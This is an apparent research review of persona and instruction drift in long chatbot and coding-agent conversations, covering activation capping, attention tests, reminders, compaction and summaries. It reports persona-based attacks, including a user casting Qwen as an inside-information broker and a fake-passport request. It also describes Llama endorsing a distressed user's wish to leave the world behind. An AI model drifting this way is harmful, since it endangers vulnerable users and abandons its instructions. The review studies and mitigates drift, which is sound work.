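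In one conversation, the model drifted toward the assistant end. The user first told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the model moved far from the assistant end. It moved back as the user asked for explanations and practical advice, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. Degradation could explain the overall return, since the broker instruction was getting further back in the context. But the model also moved away from the assistant end whenever the user asked about the broker's background and toward it with practical questions, which distance from the instruction alone does not explain.

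### Holding the persona in place

To stop this kind of drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, then:

*h* becomes *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

A floor of 10 raises a position of 7 to 10 and leaves a position of 12 unchanged. Applying such a floor at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 percent and barely reduced scores on tests of ability.

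The researchers also replayed conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply acknowledged signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The movement along the axis therefore contributed to the harmful replies. But capping would work whatever had pushed the model away from the assistant end, so its success doesn't show what caused the movement.

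A direction measured in short exchanges may also represent something different in a long one. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a direction separating true statements from false ones early in a conversation can reverse by the end, and that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points. The reversals affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stayed the same. General degradation with context length should have affected both, so the pattern fits in-context learning better.

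### Changing attention in a controlled way

A stronger test of attention decay would restore the system prompt's share of attention to its early level and no higher. For example, if the formality instruction gets 8 percent of a head's attention at turn 2 and 3 percent at turn 40, the experimenter would rerun turn 40 with each head's share reset to its turn 2 value. If the assistant stayed casual, the fall in direct attention would not explain the drift, and it would be more likely that competing text outweighs the instruction. If the assistant became formal again, the loss of attention would have contributed to the drift, but either length or competing text could have caused that loss. Repeating the test in a neutral conversation of the same length would help separate these two causes.

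The experimenter could also block attention to the assistant's earlier replies. This would shift attention to the remaining text, including the system prompt, so if the model became formal again, the extra attention to the system prompt could be the cause. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to move the freed attention to a sink token that contributes almost nothing and keep the system prompt's share fixed. Blocking the replies would also leave a gap between visible tokens, as masked filler does, so the experimenter would need to compare the result with a second run that blocks an equal amount of the user's text in similar positions.

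## What reminders, summaries and fresh starts reveal about the cause

Changing a model's attention requires access to its internals, but anyone can shorten a conversation or add a reminder to it. These repairs can also test explanations for drift, as long as the explanations predict different results.

| Repair | Learning | Degradation | Training mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction near the end | Helps as new evidence; drift returns if the user keeps writing casually | Helps; drift returns as text of any kind follows | Helps if training often put instructions just before the reply |
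| Move the instruction to the end | Little effect, because the evidence is the same | Helps if attention favours recent text | Helps if training rarely put instructions so far back |
| Summarize the history | Helps if the summary loses the casual tone | Helps by shortening the context | Helps by returning to a familiar length |
| Delete the history but keep the instruction | Helps | Helps | Helps |

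Deleting the history is the least informative repair because it removes the examples, the length and the unfamiliar situation together. Dropping the model's earlier replies or replacing the history with a verified summary also changes more than one of these at once.

A successful reminder is also hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant told to write formally has read 20 casual turns, so that the chance of a chatty reply is 97 percent. If a reminder is 100 times as likely in a formal conversation as in a casual one, it lowers that chance to 25 percent, even if the original instruction had lost no attention. A reminder also adds a second copy of the instruction, which in the earlier example with 10,000 neutral tokens would raise the instruction's share of attention from 1.5 to 2.9 percent. The split-softmax repair is ambiguous for the same reason.

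The turns after the reminder are more informative. In the Bayesian model, three more casual turns would raise the chance of a chatty reply from 25 to 53 percent, while neutral turns would leave it at 25 percent. If dilution is the cause, neutral turns should also bring the drift back.

### Compaction in a long coding session

Coding agents often use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Ding and colleagues measured the persona gap in four Claude models before and after each of five compactions in their main session. Across these 20 comparisons, the gap grew about as often as it shrank, and no model returned to its usual manner after all five compactions.

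This result is only weak evidence against degradation as the cause of the drift. If degradation were the cause, a shorter context should reduce drift, but the models read excerpts of similar length before and after compaction, so the test did not compare a long context with a short one. The later measurements also came about 100 steps after each compaction. Three of the four models can develop a gap within 25 steps, so any reset could have disappeared before it was measured. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had no clear gap to reset. The result is still a good reason not to rely on compaction to repair drift.

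### A reminder of 80 tokens

Ding and colleagues also tested a reminder of about 80 tokens, placed between the coding session and the question. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of an assistant answering a request for a list of files with only the command. Nearly all of the 23 models then scored close to the maximum of 3 for sounding like an assistant.

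The table shows the average scores of the four Claude models. For the last column, the researchers put the statement about the model's identity in the system prompt instead.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Session, then reminder | Session, with the statement in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
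| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 2.50 |

The reminder did more than undo the drift. Sonnet 4.5 scored twice as high after the reminder as after filler, and Opus 4.1's score tripled even though the session had not lowered it. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the reminder as a general aid to compliance rather than a specific cure for drift. The reminder also nearly gives the model the answers, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences is unlikely to name a favourite programming language.

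Testing the two parts separately supports this interpretation. The statement about identity alone raised the persona score to about 3, but models obeyed a request for a single line of code only about 30 percent of the time. The example alone raised compliance with that request to about 95 percent but left the persona score at its drifted level. Each part seems to have worked as an instruction or example for one behaviour, since restoring the assistant's manner in general should have improved both.

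Position mattered less than wording. With the statement in the system prompt, before the whole session, the models still improved 80 to 90 percent as much as they did with the late reminder. The late reminder also included the example, so position may explain even less of the difference. However, the context was only about 7,500 tokens long, and position could matter more in a longer one. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) has a similar problem. It adds both a prominent heading and a closing reminder, so it cannot separate the effect of prominence from that of position.

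For Sonnet 4.5, the reminder still had its full effect after 20 further exchanges, but these were short and neutral, such as "run the tests" followed by "done". This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because in-context learning would cause no relapse after neutral exchanges and context-length degradation would cause little after so few tokens. Twenty exchanges from the real session would have been a better test.

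A reminder can even cause a new failure. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models in conversations where the user had cancelled or changed a rule. The models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases when they had only the conversation, and in 26 of 35 when they also had a list of active rules that still included it. Because the models had almost always dropped the rule correctly without the list, the outdated list acted as a new instruction rather than restoring lost attention.

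### Varying what the reminder contains

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares reminders that differ in content and timing. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Every four messages, judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. Without reminders, the average total symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

The researchers added reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the total had moved by about four points from its first value.

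| Reminder | Timing | Typical number | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona description | Fixed | 3 | 35% |
| Full persona description | After drift | 4 | 38% |
| "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt", plus one sentence | Fixed | 3 | 22% |
| The same two sentences | After drift | 5 | 27% |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | After drift | 3 | 87% |

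The two-sentence reminder helped even though it didn't mention ADHD, so the models must still have been able to use the description in the system prompt. This is evidence against simple forgetting, but the description could have lost influence until the reminder drew attention to it. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better overall, but it gave the models both a recent copy and more evidence about how to behave.

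The tailored instruction worked best, but it was based on the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so it may have taught the models to do well on the questionnaire instead of restoring the persona as a whole. Waiting for drift before intervening did not work consistently better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

Each reminder was visible for only one reply. With the fixed schedule, the total fell by about five points on average over intervals without a reminder and barely changed over intervals with one. If simple learning caused the decline, the benefit should last longer, because the improved reply stays in the conversation as an example. The decline instead resumed quickly, which fits a loss of influence better. But the intervals without a reminder include the steep decline before the first reminder, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The study also didn't test a neutral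 message in place of the reminder, which would show how much any interruption helps.

### Keeping instructions apart from the history

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* describes a system that treats standing instructions differently from the rest of the conversation:

1. A small model identifies instructions that apply to all later replies, such as a word limit, and the system keeps them at the start of the context.
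2. The system compresses each of the main model's replies into eight vectors, but also stores the original text.
3. For each new message, the system scores the earlier exchanges for relevance. It includes the most relevant in full, gives the next group with compressed replies, and leaves out the rest.

The researchers tested this mainly with Mistral-7B. On conversations of more than 60 turns, it raised the average quality score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. Keeping only the last five exchanges lowered the score to 5.03, so simply shortening the context did not help. A separate test measured how well the model followed a standing instruction:

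| What the model saw | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Full history | 5.76 |
| History with compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Selected exchanges, with no separate store of instructions | 1.95 |
| Stored instructions and selected exchanges | 8.18 |
| Stored instructions and all earlier replies | 6.63 |
| Stored instructions and no earlier replies | 7.89 |

The system often left out the instruction to begin every answer with "O" because that instruction has little in common with a question about sport. The model could not follow an instruction it had not received, so the score of 1.95 is not evidence of drift, though it looks like strong evidence for protecting instructions.

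The last two rows bear more directly on the cause. The instruction was in the same place in both, and removing the earlier replies raised the score by 1.26. The model may have been imitating replies that broke the instruction, or the shorter context may have helped. The study has no length-matched control to separate these explanations. The full system also uses additional trained weights, which may explain part of its advantage over the full-history baseline.

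### Asking for the instruction before testing it

If a model can't restate an instruction, it has probably lost access to it. Kruthof used this test to rule out simple forgetting. Researchers have to ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise the model's answer would remind it of the instruction.

Zhu and Yuan did this with rules such as "all responses in exactly three bullet points", in conversations of up to 12 turns. The models could restate the rule in 70 of the 79 cases where their reply had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could restate the rule at a similar rate, in 27 of 32 cases.

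Few of these failures came from the conversation growing longer, since the success rate averaged 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Asking a model to state the rule is also an imperfect test of whether it can still access the rule. In a smaller check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the rule in only 1 of 10 cases but followed it in 6. In one case, it refused to state a rule it had just followed.

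Even if a model restates an instruction perfectly, its drift could come from either in-context learning or context-length degradation. Asking about the instruction directs attention to it, so the model may recall it easily and still give it too little weight in an ordinary reply. Some failures may also just be miscounts. At 50 turns, six models restated every numerical rule but broke 5 of 24, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply.

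Kruthof also had the models reflect on the original brief within the same conversation, after the second and fourth turns. If the constraints had merely lost influence, this should have helped. The share of runs with a broken or stretched constraint fell from 55 to 36 percent for Qwen3-235B and from 99 to 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by less than 4 points for three other models.

The user kept asking for improvements after each reflection, and those requests may have outweighed the reflection. When the user wrote only "Continue." for the same number of turns, the models scored about a third of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, for following the constraints. The longest conversation filled 6.3 percent of the context window. The content of the requests therefore explains more of the problem than length does. However, a request to "add one more component" is also an instruction,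 not just evidence to learn from.

### A reminder against neutral text of the same length

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compares a reminder with filler of the same length, a control that the other reminder studies lack. A model had to keep a counter over 200 steps, with a block of irrelevant text before each message. In one condition, a reminder just before the message gave the last correct value. In another, the reminder was replaced with the words "no tracking information" and enough dots to match its length in tokens. The model did better with the reminder, so the reminder's content helped.

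However, this reminder gives the model a number it has lost, whereas a reminder to write formally repeats an instruction still in the context. The study also tested a single reminder after the model's first error, but the results did not show whether the correction lasted.

A reminder should restore formality better than neutral text whether the drift comes from learning or degradation, so an experiment would need a third condition to tell them apart. After 20 casual exchanges, the user could send a reminder of the instruction to be formal, a neutral message, or a very formal message that does not mention the instruction, all of equal length. The very formal message should also make the assistant's replies more formal if the assistant has learned from the user's tone, but it should do no better than the neutral message if the instruction has only lost influence. Following each message with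 either casual or neutral exchanges would then show what brings the drift back.

### A summary that keeps the facts and loses the tone

A summary that changed the tone of the history but kept its facts could help tell the explanations apart. Tian's paraphrasing experiment came close to this but did not test whether an instruction regained its influence.

For the formality example, researchers could write two summaries of the conversation with the same length and facts, one casual and one formal. They could test each summary alone and with enough neutral filler to match the original conversation's length. If in-context learning causes the drift, the formal summary should reduce it more than the casual one at both lengths. If context-length degradation causes the drift, both summaries should reduce it about equally when tested alone, and adding the filler should bring it back.

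Ordinary compaction is too uncontrolled for this purpose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent could therefore get worse after compaction because it lost its instructions, even if the shorter context helped. To prevent this, the experimenter should keep the system prompt word for word.

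A summary also introduces its own tone. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that this tone can change which matters seem settled and how much caution seems warranted. Some coding tools also tell the agent that they have summarized its history. The two summaries being compared should therefore include the same notice and express the same degree of certainty, so that only their tone differs.
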